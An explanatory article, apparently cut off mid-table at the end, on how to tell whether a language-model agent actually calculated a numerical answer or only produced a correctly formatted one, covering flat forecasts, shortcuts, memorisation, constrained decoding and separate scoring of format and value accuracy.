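# Format compliance and real computation in language-model agents: how to tell whether a numerical answer was calculated

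## A valid format and the calculation behind it

A language-model agent can return a table with the right columns and number of rows without having calculated the numbers in it. Such an answer is format-compliant, meaning that it has the requested form, whatever its values. People who evaluate agents on forecasting, data analysis or plain arithmetic usually also want to know whether the agent did the calculation that the task calls for. A format check is easy to run and gives a clear yes or no, but evidence of calculation is harder to get, and each method provides only part of it.

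A language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, so the model produces the digits of a forecast in the same way as the words of a sentence. An agent is a language model with software that lets it work on a task in steps, and a tool is a program that the agent can call at a step. In *GlucoAgent* (2026), a system for forecasting a person's blood glucose, the agent's two tools are a Python interpreter and a tool for submitting the forecast. The agent writes a program, receives the output and decides what to run next. It has at most 16 turns. Python is unavailable in the last two, which are reserved for submitting the forecast and correcting an invalid submission.

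Many systems have fewer components than this. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) place systems on a scale of agency, with the low end being a model that receives a prompt and produces a forecast in a single step. A language-only agent is near the low end because it answers from text alone, without running code or using a specialised numerical model.

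A schema is a machine-checkable description of the requested form of an answer, such as its fields, their types and the number of rows. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, for instance, a developer supplies a schema for JSON, a common data format, and the model's answer follows it unless the model refuses the request or reaches its output length limit. An answer that follows the schema includes every required field, and any field with a fixed list of allowed values contains only values from that list.

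### Ten copies of the last value

Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Scientific Foundation Model Collaboration*, describe a case that clearly shows the gap between format and calculation. They gave a language-only agent, built on OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano, 50 consecutive values of the NASDAQ share index and asked for the next 10. They had put the values on a standard scale and replaced the dates with anonymous, renumbered timestamps to make it harder for the model to rely on remembered market history. The agent had to return its answer as a table with exactly two columns, timestamp and value, and no explanation.

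The last observation before a forecast begins marks the forecast origin, here the 50th value. The number of future steps to cover is the horizon, here 10. Call the origin T, the horizon H, an observed value y and a forecast value ŷ. The simplest forecast that uses the data at all is then

ŷ(T+h) = y(T), for every h from 1 to H.

This is the persistence forecast, which carries the last observed value across the whole horizon. Textbooks also call it the naive or no-change forecast.

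According to Li and colleagues, the agent first parsed the task as a set of output requirements: ten future timestamps, two columns and nothing else. It then looked over the 50 numbers and chose a conservative continuation to avoid adding swings or trends that the data did not support. Finally, it extended the timestamps by ten and gave each new one the last observed value. This produced a fully valid table containing the persistence forecast.

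The same gpt-5-nano was then connected to Chronos, a time-series foundation model, which is pretrained on many numerical series to forecast new ones. The language model extracted the series and the horizon from the prompt and passed them to Chronos, which produced the ten values. The language model then checked their number, timestamps and scale and laid them out as a table. This answer scored 0.701 on utility, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the forecast error grows, compared with 0.605 for the ten copies. Both tables satisfied the schema, so a format check alone would have rated the two agents equal.

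Li and colleagues conclude that a language model can follow instructions and meet formatting requirements without performing the underlying numerical computation. The case supports this, but one instance from a benchmark of 200 is thin evidence for their further claim that this is a common failure mode. The instance also covers only one short stretch of one index. A different stretch might have put the two scores in the other order, since share prices often resemble a random walk, for which "no change" is a hard forecast to beat.

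The model was also small. On its model page, *GPT-5 nano*, OpenAI describes it as the fastest and cheapest version of GPT-5, good for summarising and classifying. OpenAI has since deprecated the August 2025 snapshot and recommends GPT-5.6 Luna for new low-cost workloads.

Some agents make errors other than repeating the last price. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports on tool-using models that forecast the prices of S&P 500 stocks over horizons of one to 126 trading days. Existing models predicted a gain in 69–76% of tasks, but prices rose in only 51%. A check for flat forecasts alone would have missed this bias toward gains, because an agent that repeats the last price never predicts a gain.

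There is also some doubt about why the NASDAQ forecast came out flat. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a specialised forecasting model. But they also report that the agent chose the flat line as the cautious option, and a language model working in text may be able to fit a straight line to 50 numbers. So the flat forecast does not show that the agent was unable to produce a richer one.

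### Three claims about one answer

When someone says that an agent "got the forecast right", they may mean any of three things:

1. The answer has the right form.
2. Its values are right.
3. Its values came from a suitable procedure.

An answer can have the right format and the wrong value. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* gives a schema for a maths tutor asked to solve 8x + 31 = 2. The schema requires a list of steps, each with an explanation and an output, followed by a final answer. Each explanation, output and final answer is a string, so it can contain any text. The solution is x = −29/8, but "x = 4" with a few lines of bad algebra would also satisfy the schema. Requiring a number instead of a string would not help, because 4 is a number. The schema could exclude every wrong answer only if it contained the right one, which would make asking the model unnecessary.

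Larger and newer models are better at following a format, but they still meet format requirements more reliably than requirements that need calculation. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) attaches numerical requirements to a forecast, including a range for its level and an intensity for particular events. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the level range on 97.41% of samples but met every specified intensity on only 81.57%. Keeping a series within a range is close to following a formatting rule, whereas giving an event the right size requires arithmetic on the values around it.

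An answer can also have the wrong format when the calculation behind it is sound. An agent might fit a good model but return eleven rows when the task asked for ten. In the same benchmark, forecasts written directly by a language model seldom had the wrong length on short horizons but often did on longer ones. The NASDAQ task asked for only ten rows, so its length was easy to get right.

An answer with the right form and the right value still leaves the third claim open, because a shortcut can also produce the right number. A shortcut is a simple rule that gives a plausible answer without the calculation the task requires. For example, if the task is to find the mean of 4, 9, 7, 5 and 10, the sum is 35 and the mean is 7. An agent that copies the middle item of the list also answers 7, and a grader who sees only the answer will give it full marks. If the last number were 15 instead of 10,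 the mean would be 8, but the copying rule would still give 7.

Different forecasting methods often produce the same numbers. For the series 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, a fitted straight line and the persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, agree at every horizon. They differ on 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, where the line gives 12, 14, 16 and the persistence forecast gives 10, 10, 10. A test set made up mostly of flat series would do little to distinguish the two methods, however many series it contained.

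A model can also recall a correct value from memory. *Profit Mirage* (2025) describes a set of 2,000 questions about financial markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as what NVIDIA's closing price was on a given day. A price within 1% of the true value earned full credit. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 showed substantial memorisation, especially of how markets had reacted to specific events. If an evaluator gave one of these models the prices up to some day in 2022 and asked for the next one, a close answer would be weak evidence that the model could forecast.

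The same problem arises when the input is text. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) considers a model reading a 2021 statement by the US central bank's rate-setting committee. A model trained on later commentary can remember that inflation rose, so it doesn't need to infer the coming rise from the statement. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) calls reasoning and recall "indistinguishable" within the predictions, which is true if the predictions are taken alone. The paper proposes querying the model separately for what it recalls, without giving it any information from the time, and checking whether the recall collapses for events after its training data ends.

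A suspicion that a model recalled an answer from memory also needs evidence. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) withdraws the assumption that publication before a model's training cutoff shows that particular sentences entered its training data. An early date makes recall possible, but the evaluator still has to find out whether it happened. In the NASDAQ case, Li and colleagues sensibly removed the dates, which are the easiest cue. The shape of the series remains visible, however, and a distinctive crash or rally might still reveal the period.

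Wrong values do not prove that the procedure was unsuitable. Nobody can forecast a share index exactly, and even the forecast from Chronos, a model built for forecasting, scored well below perfect. A grader who assumed that every wrong value meant no calculation had been done would also fail forecasters who had done one.

### A definition that can be tested

The third claim is the hardest to check because it concerns how the answer was produced, and the evaluator mostly sees the answer. Defining "real computation" in terms of inputs and outputs makes the claim testable. Here it means that the answer changes with the input in the same way as the result of the required procedure would.

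Let f be the required procedure and a(x) the agent's answer to the input x. Here, the agent computes f if a(x) stays close to f(x) across the range of inputs that the task covers, including inputs it has not seen before. How close it must be depends on the task. A sum of whole numbers must be exact, while a forecast can be less precise. The agent that copies the middle item fails as soon as the 10 becomes a 15. Recall also fails if the evaluator alters the price history and the agent still returns the true historical price, because the history did not determine the answer.

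By this definition, the persistence forecast in the NASDAQ task depends on only the last of the 50 input values. Replacing the first 49 with a steady climb or a steady fall would not change the ten forecast numbers, but it would tilt a fitted trend up or down.

Testing whether a forecast depends on its input takes several inputs, and the case study has only one. An agent that always repeated the last value would return these ten copies, but so would a careful statistical procedure that looked for a trend, found none and fell back on "no change". The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* notes that this forecast is optimal when the series is a random walk. The table alone doesn't show which of the two happened. To find out, one would have to give the agent a series with an unmistakable trend and check whether it still repeats the last value.

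Under this definition, the evaluator must also specify the required procedure. That is simple for a mean or a regression, but most forecasting tasks, including the NASDAQ prompt's request for the next ten values, don't name a method. The evaluator can set a minimum requirement instead, for example that the forecast must respond to any clear trend or repeating seasonal pattern in the series. If the prompt had specified carrying the last value forward, ten copies of that value would have been the complete calculation.

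A network that returns correct means for thousands of fresh lists may carry out something like the addition a person would do, or it may use another internal method that gives the same results over the range tested. Both meet the definition. The agent's own description of its steps does not settle which method it used. Xu and colleagues point out that a coherent record of an agent's steps does not guarantee faithful reasoning, since agents can reach conclusions that the preceding steps do not support. The three steps in the NASDAQ case are likewise a plausible account of the ten copies, but a test on changed inputs would be better evidence.

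The definition also doesn't require an external tool. A language-only agent that gets the means right on new lists has computed them, even though it ran no code. Access to a Python interpreter doesn't guarantee that an agent computed its answer. In *GlucoAgent*, running a program and submitting a forecast are separate actions, and an agent in any system built that way could run a sound analysis and then submit different numbers.

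## How a model can fill in numbers without calculating them

The format of an answer and the numbers in it come from largely separate processes. Developers can enforce the format with instructions, retries or software that blocks invalid text, but none of these checks the numbers against the data. The model produces the numbers by predicting which digits should come next.

### How developers secure the form

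The simplest method is to describe the form in the prompt, as the NASDAQ task did with its two columns and ten rows. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, report that prompting works well for basic schemas but often fails on complex ones. They collected about 40,000 schemas and asked models for JSON that satisfied them. GPT-4o did best among the models without extra training, succeeding on 61% of the tests. The schemas in these tests were nested about 17 levels deep on average, which makes them much harder than a two-column table.

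Training can also improve the form of a model's answers without making it much better at maths. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B with rewards that came partly from a program that checks JSON against its schema. The model's success rate on the schema tests rose from 36% to 80%. On grade-school maths problems, also answered in JSON, its accuracy fell from 96% to 91%, and on a harder set it rose from 86% to 88%.

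A harness, the software that passes prompts to a model and reads its answers, can also request another answer when the first is unreadable. Li and colleagues allowed every system in their benchmark up to two such retries, and note that language-only agents benefited more from them than did agents connected to a specialised model. These retries happen only when parsing fails, so a readable table of wrong numbers doesn't trigger one.

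Suppose 80% of a model's attempts are readable, 30% of the readable ones are correct, and attempts are independent. With a single attempt, 24% of answers are correct, 56% are readable but wrong, and 20% are unreadable. With up to two retries when an attempt is unreadable, the readable share rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. About 30% of answers are then correct and 69% are readable but wrong. The retries nearly eliminate format failures, but most of those failures become wrong numbers in the right format.

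Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. It works in four steps:

1. Software converts the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid answers.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The software uses the grammar and the text so far to find the tokens that could continue a valid answer.
4. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and selects the next token from them.

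If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A, if v is in A, and p′(v) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model is given the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and a schema with one field, "forecast", of type number. Continuing the steady rise gives 20.0, while repeating the last value gives 18.0. For simplicity, assume each character is one token. At the start of the number, the model gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.5, the digit 2 a probability of 0.3 and a quotation mark a probability of 0.2. A quotation mark would begin a string, so the software blocks it and rescales the probabilities of the two digits to 0.625 and 0.375.

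The blocking leaves the odds of the digit 1 over the digit 2 unchanged at five to three. Both 18.0 and 20.0 are numbers, so both satisfy the schema. The grammar contains nothing about the five observations, so it cannot favour 20.0. A stricter schema could require a value between 0 and 100, or an array of exactly ten values, but it would still accept the repeated 18.0.

Blocking the quotation mark can also remove a useful warning, because a model that would have written "not enough data" has to supply a number instead. A developer can avoid this by letting the field hold a null value. Lu and colleagues add that constrained decoding can lower the quality of the output, particularly with complex schemas.

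### Repetition, copying and caution

Language models can produce reasonable forecasts just by continuing a pattern in text. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote time series as strings of digits and had GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue them. Neither model had been trained on those series, yet their forecasts matched or beat those of purpose-built models on several benchmarks. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the models' bias toward simple, repeated patterns, which suits data with regular seasonal cycles. A model can continue a series such as 4, 8, 6, 4, 8, 6 by repeating it, without doing any arithmetic.

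The results also depended on how the digits were formatted. GPT-3 split the number 42235630 into the tokens 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit could change the split completely. Putting spaces between the digits gave each its own token and improved GPT-3's forecasts. The spaces made LLaMA-2's forecasts worse, because it already gave each digit its own token. A procedure that worked on the numerical values would give the same forecast with or without spaces.

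A model can also copy a longer stretch of its input. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) describes a rule that finds the earlier stretch most similar to the latest values and copies what came after it. If the rule compares stretches of two values in the series 3, 7, 5, 1, 3, 7, the final 3, 7 matches the opening 3, 7, so the forecast is 5, 1, 3, 7, and then the same four values again.

Zhang and Gilpin compared this rule with six time-series foundation models on 135 simulated chaotic systems, giving each model 512 past values. The copying rule had a lower forecast error than all six and used roughly a millionth of the computation that Chronos did. Chronos also often forecast these systems by copying, but it beat the rule on shorter inputs, partly because it is good at continuing a local trend.

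An agent that calls a specialised model may still get a copied answer. In the NASDAQ case, Chronos had only 50 values to work from, so it is more plausible that it continued a trend than that it copied a stretch of them, but its better score doesn't show which it did.

The evidence on copying is less direct for language models. Most language models are transformers, which contain components called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads together could copy whole stretches of a series, which would help explain why models trained on text can forecast at all. But they tested time-series models, so this remains a hypothesis for language-only agents.

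Copying is sometimes the right method. It gives exact forecasts on a series that repeats exactly, and Zhang and Gilpin show that their rule is closely related to established techniques for forecasting nonlinear systems. It also uses the whole input, unlike the persistence forecast. Copying becomes a shortcut when the task calls for another method, such as regression.

Caution can also lead to a flat line. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be one higher than the last, one lower or unchanged. Repeating the last value gives an average absolute error of 2/3. Predicting a rise of one gives errors of 0, 2 and 1, which average 1. The difference is larger for squared errors, which average 2/3 and 5/3. A forecaster who had worked this out would choose the flat line, so the caution that Li and colleagues reported in the NASDAQ case could have had a sound basis.

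Some flat forecasts settle at the average of the series instead of its last value. Zhang and Gilpin found this in TimesFM and Time-MoE, two foundation models trained to minimise squared error. At long horizons, their forecasts lost the oscillations in the data and converged to the mean. If a series swings between −1 and 1 and ends at 0.9, such a forecast moves towards 0, while the persistence forecast stays at 0.9. An evaluator who looks only for copies of the last value would miss these forecasts.

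### Arithmetic inside a model

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, answer problems like 226 − 68 without written steps. Each of these problems has a single correct answer, whereas several different forecasts can be reasonable.

They mainly used activation patching. They ran a model on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one internal component with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the right answer then became much less likely, the component was important. They narrowed the search to individual neurons and found that about 200 in each middle and later layer, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic.

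Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to a particular remainder, or to two equal numbers. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics", meaning rules that help but aren't sufficient on their own. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

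The mechanism was not fully reliable. When Llama3-8B got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons had boosted the correct answer slightly less than they did for sums it got right. Nikankin and colleagues first suspected that the wrong sums had too few relevant neurons, but on average they had more than the right ones.

One could conclude that such a model only imitates calculation. But partial rules can produce an exact answer if there are enough of them. Suppose that three rules apply to 226 − 68:

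- The result is between 150 and 180.
- Its last digit is 8.
- It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

The range and the last digit leave 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158 has the right remainder. None of the rules performs the whole subtraction, but together they determine the result. If a model had reliable rules for every range and remainder the task could involve, its answers would always be right, even on problems it had never seen. Under the input-output definition of real computation, that model would be calculating.

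Subtraction as taught in school is also a collection of small rules, one for each pair of digits and another for borrowing. Those rules work for numbers of any length, whereas rules learned for results up to 1,000 may fail on larger ones. Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers that fit into one token, which for Llama3-8B means numbers up to 1,000. They caution that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

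Other research has found mechanisms that look more like a procedure. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, proposes separate pathways for coarse and fine numerical processing, according to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026). For 47 + 38, a rough estimate of 80 to 89 and a last digit of 5 would be enough to give 85. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) counts the Anthropic study as evidence for structured, algorithmic mechanisms, but the two pathways could also be described as a pair of well-chosen heuristics. The 2026 paper concludes that there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

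Naganna and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same neurons when the format of an arithmetic problem changes. In three Llama models, they found a small set of neurons that was important for arithmetic written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They then took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

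They conclude that the failures came from how the shared neurons were activated, not from each format having its own mechanism. But the copied activity came from a run that had already reached the right answer, so the repair may mainly show that these neurons carry the answer. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't infer from one failed word problem that a model cannot do the arithmetic.

Partial rules are most likely to fail on close cases. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models which of two quantities was larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. Here the larger number points to the first quantity and the larger unit to the second. The correct answer depends on the sum of the two differences on a logarithmic scale:

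log(110/1.2) + log(0.01/1) ≈ −0.04.

The negative sign means that 1.2 m is larger, and the small magnitude means that the two quantities are close. Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models tested, was accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict the model's preferences from different cues. For close comparisons of metric lengths, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76%. This suggests that the model was combining these cues instead of converting both lengths to the same unit. A test of mostly easy comparisons would have hidden this, because the cues usually lead to the right answer on those.

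### Operations that fail on a series

Forecasting and data-analysis tasks usually involve many numbers. *Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation* (Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 18 operations, using 2,360 real time series on topics such as crime rates and national debt. The reference answers came from Python scripts, and for sums, averages, interpolation and forecasts, any answer within 5% of the reference was accepted.

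| Operation | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the maximum | 100% | 100% |
| Find the maximum within a range of years | 76% | 97% |
| Average the whole series | 74% | 100% |
| Add up the whole series | 50% | 100% |
| Add up a range of years | 48% | 90% |
| Average a range of years | 30% | 23% |
| Fill a gap by linear interpolation | 90% | 100% |
| Forecast the next value by linear regression | 26% | 56% |

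GPT-4o did well when it had to pick out one value or work with two neighbouring ones, but much worse when it had to combine many. Linear interpolation and linear regression both use a straight line, but interpolation uses only the values on either side of a gap, while regression uses the whole series.

Many of GPT-4o's answers look like estimates. Only 30% of its averages were within 1% of the reference, but 74% were within 5%. For sums of the whole series, the figures were 15% and 50%. If GPT-4o had added correctly, nearly all its answers would have been within 1%, as o1's were. An estimate of about the right size is hard to spot by eye, and the format doesn't help, since none of GPT-4o's whole-series sums or regression forecasts contained a format error, even when they were wrong.

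The prompt may have contributed to the errors, because a demand for a bare number can leave a model without room to calculate. Arai and colleagues told the models to give only a number, with no intermediate steps, because the answers were otherwise hard to compare. GPT-4o therefore had to give the sum of a whole series straight away, whereas OpenAI o1, a reasoning model, writes out working that the user doesn't see before it answers. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are far better at mathematics, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail.

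Scores for averaging over a range of years were oddly low. OpenAI o1 added up a range correctly 90% of the time but averaged one correctly 23% of the time, though averaging requires only an additional count and division. All 18 models and model versions, weak and strong alike, scored between 11% and 31%. Arai and colleagues examined 20 failures of a smaller reasoning model and found that it had picked out the wrong values each time. Although they had also checked ten reference answers for each operation, such uniformly low scores could mean that the task is ambiguous or that some reference answers are wrong.

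### Whether the text loses information

Li and colleagues offer a more fundamental explanation for why language-only agents do badly on numerical data. They argue that turning data into text discards information that no later reasoning can recover. Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let X be the original data, T(X) its version as text and Y the value to be predicted. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Since the text is produced from the data alone,

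I(Y; T(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

The text can contain as much information about the future as the data did, but no more. To conclude that it contains less, Li and colleagues assume that the text omits something relevant to the prediction.

They also express the loss as a forecast error. Let R*(X) be the lowest average squared error that any method could achieve from the data, and R*(T) the lowest that any method could achieve from the text. The difference is

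R*(T) − R*(X) = E[(E[Y | X] − E[Y | T(X)])²].

E[Y | X] is the best prediction of Y from the data, and E[Y | T(X)] is the best prediction from the text. The outer E averages over all cases. If the two predictions are always the same, the difference is zero.

Rounding is one way the assumption can hold. The series 1.001, 1.002, 1.003, 1.004 rises steadily, but with two decimals it prints as 1.00 four times, and reasoning about that text can't recover the trend. Information is also lost when a developer cuts off the start of a long series or leaves out a useful column.

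With three decimals, the text contains every digit, so anyone could recover the original series from it. The best prediction from the text is then the same as the best prediction from the data, so the assumption fails and the difference is zero. Splitting the digits into tokens may make them harder to use, but it does not remove any, so this result still holds.

For a particular language model with average error R, the distance from the best possible forecast has two parts:

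R − R*(X) = [R − R*(T)] + [R*(T) − R*(X)].

The first bracket is the error the model adds by imperfectly processing what the text contains. The second is the information lost in the text. When all the digits are printed, the second bracket is zero, so the whole gap comes from the model's processing.

The NASDAQ case seems to be of this type. Li and colleagues store the input of every benchmark task as a string, so Chronos worked from values already in the text. By the data-processing inequality, it had no more information about the next ten values than the language-only agent did. Its higher score must have come from how it processed the input values, or from luck on a single series.

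Li and colleagues prove that an agent with access to a specialised model can achieve a lower error than any language-only agent. The proof assumes that the specialised model is better on the relevant data than every possible language-only model, and that connecting the two models does not make the specialised one worse. The conclusion follows almost immediately, since an agent that can call the better model can do at least as well as that model. The theorem is valid, but it assumes the advantage it is meant to establish.

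They justify this assumption with the information-loss result. But that result compares the best possible methods, and Chronos is one particular model with errors of its own. Even if a prompt left something out, a good method applied to the text could still beat a mediocre one applied to the full data. This might happen with the copying rule in Zhang and Gilpin's experiments, which beat Chronos on long chaotic series. A language model that carried out the same rule on the printed digits would beat Chronos too.

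If an agent's prompt left out relevant digits, the remedy is to supply them. If the prompt included them all, the agent might do better with a stronger model, room to write out its working, or a short program run on the same numbers.

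## Scoring format and correctness separately

An evaluator can give each answer two marks, one for satisfying the schema and one for having the right values. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with these results:

| | Right values | Wrong values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the schema | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Breaks the schema | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Let N be the number of tasks, V the number of valid answers (those that satisfy the schema) and R the number of valid answers with the right values. Four rates describe the results:

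- Schema validity = V / N = 90/100 = 90%
- Value accuracy over all tasks = R / N = 54/100 = 54%
- Value accuracy among valid answers = R / V = 54/90 = 60%
- Wrong-but-valid rate = (V − R) / N = 36/100 = 36%

Accuracy over all tasks equals validity times accuracy among valid answers, here 90% × 60% = 54%. Validity equals accuracy over all tasks plus the wrong-but-valid rate, here 54% + 36% = 90%.

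The rate of wrong-but-valid answers should be reported separately because format checks and retries miss them. An agent with 54 right answers and 46 invalid ones has the same accuracy over all tasks as one with 54 right and 46 wrong-but-valid answers, but only the second agent's errors go straight to the next program.

Four answers in the table have the right values in a broken format, such as a correct number with a sentence in front of it. The formulas above give them no credit, because a program that requires the schema could not use them. A grader who extracted the numbers from the text would report 58% accuracy. Either choice is reasonable, but the evaluator has to say which one they used.

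Whether an answer is valid depends on the program that reads it. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) asked five small models to write tool calls in JSON. In the best condition, only 5% of the raw responses were valid JSON. After a parser stripped the surrounding text, 83% were readable and 79% were correct calls. An evaluator should therefore use the same parser as the software that will receive the answers. With 100 prompts per condition, the 95% confidence interval around the 79% ran from 70% to 86%, so small differences between agents could be due to chance.

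For forecasts, the evaluator also has to decide before the run what counts as correct, such as an error within a fixed tolerance or smaller than a reference forecast's.

### What a strict schema can cost

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured these outcomes for models small enough to run on a phone or a cheap graphics card. The main experiment used two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion. Each model answered 1,000 generated problems in five modes, from free text to an enforced schema, for 15,000 answers in all. The problems were of five kinds: two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking an object through swaps, Boolean logic, and choosing the arguments of a tool call.

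The main comparison is between prompting for JSON and using constrained decoding to enforce a schema with only an answer field. The accuracy among valid answers follows from Ray's other figures.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validity | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right values in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Value accuracy over all tasks | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Value accuracy among valid answers | 19.5% | 11.0% |
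| Wrong-but-valid rate | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the schema reduced the share of answers with correct values by 8.7 percentage points. But in the prompt-only mode, 7.7 points of the correct values were in malformed answers that a program could not have used, so the share of usable correct answers fell by only one point. Enforcement changed the wrong answers more, and most of them were now in a valid format.

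In the arithmetic problems, right values in any format fell from 32.2% to 5.3% with the schema, while valid answers with the right value rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. A report that included only one of these figures would make the schema look either very harmful or slightly helpful.

Ray defines the constraint tax as the accuracy lost when a constraint replaces a baseline mode on the same problems:

Tax = max(0, accuracy in the baseline mode − accuracy under the constraint).

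If the constraint improves accuracy, the tax is zero. This happened with SmolLM2, which did so poorly with prompt-only JSON that the enforced schema helped. Averaging the tax over many models would overstate how much schemas reduce accuracy, because every gain would count as zero.

A calendar task showed the clearest loss in correctness. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting and had to return an object with details such as the date, start time, duration and attendee. When only the prompt specified the format, 91.5% of the objects would have booked the right meeting, compared with 48.0% when the decoder enforced the same schema. Every object was valid in both cases, so the 43.5-point loss came entirely from wrong values.

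All 104 failures under the enforced schema had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. In one case, the request was for 30 minutes and the model wrote 180. Errors this concentrated may come from how this model and decoder handle one integer field, so the 43.5-point drop is a poor estimate of how much schemas reduce accuracy in general. Still, it shows that accuracy can fall by almost half while validity stays at 100%.

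### Working before formatting

An answer-only schema, like the demand for bare numbers in the tests by Arai and colleagues, leaves no room for visible working. A reasoning field can help, but only if it comes before the answer, because the model writes the fields in order.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested this on 100 hard competition maths problems. GPT-4o solved 56% of them in free text and 17% when it had to return JSON with only an answer. It solved 59% when the JSON also included one reasoning field. Both schemas required JSON, so the drop to 17% came from leaving out the working.

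Long schemas can also lower accuracy by making answers too long for the token limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of the problems in free text but 53% with a detailed schema that asked for its approach, steps and checks. About half of its answers had hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, accuracy rose to 84%.

Fan reports no parsing failures in these tests, but the scoring program took the last number in the text whenever it could not read the JSON. It therefore scored many truncated answers as wrong values. A strict format check would have marked them invalid and pointed the evaluator to the length limit.

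One way to avoid both problems is to let the model solve the task in free text and convert the result afterwards. In Fan's tests, this raised Haiku's accuracy with the detailed schema from 54% to 82%. Ray tried a similar mode, called delayed constraint, on four small models with 20 problems of each kind. All the outputs were valid, and accuracy was 40.7%, the highest in the comparison, versus 26.8% with an enforced answer-only schema and 24.5% with JSON requested in the prompt.

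Even so, 59.3% of the delayed answers were wrong but valid, compared with 45.5% of the prompt-only answers. The delayed mode produced more right answers, but it also removed the invalid ones that a program could have caught. Because the study had few problems per model, Ray treats it as a guide to design. The calendar task adds no evidence for delaying, because its "delayed" version only repackaged the prompt-only objects and so was certain to get the same 91.5%.

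### Whether larger models pay the same cost

A schema's effect on a small model's accuracy is a poor guide to its effect on a larger model's. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four structured formats on maths, science and logic problems. All six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, lost accuracy on average. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt requested the format. The fourth, GPT-5 nano, which produced the flat NASDAQ forecast, lost about five points.

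In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy loss to asking for a format rather than enforcing it. In the open-weight models, constrained decoding raised compliance from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy only from 57.3% to 55.7%. Ray found much larger losses from enforcement, probably because Ray's main enforced schema had no room for working, while Lee and colleagues' schemas had a reasoning field before the answer.

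Fan's results for stronger models are less settled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 89% of the hard maths problems with or without JSON. But when Fan later reran the test with the detailed schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's service, which is possible, but the discrepancy makes the original result harder to rely on. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition maths problems, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

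An evaluator can measure how the required format affects accuracy by giving the agent the same tasks in free text and in that format. If accuracy is much higher in free text, the schema or the token limit is a more likely cause of the wrong values than an inability to do the calculation.

### Valid answers with wrong values

Stronger models still make many value errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on extracting facts from documents. The benchmark has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on page images and 115 on recorded meetings. Each record includes a question and a JSON schema. Every model received the images and recordings as text, so the scores do not depend on its ability to process images or audio. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could.

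Value accuracy here is the share of individual fields that exactly match the reference, and every field of an invalid answer scores zero. The table shows the best results for each kind of source. The last column is value accuracy divided by validity.

| Source | Best model | Valid JSON | Value accuracy | Value accuracy among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
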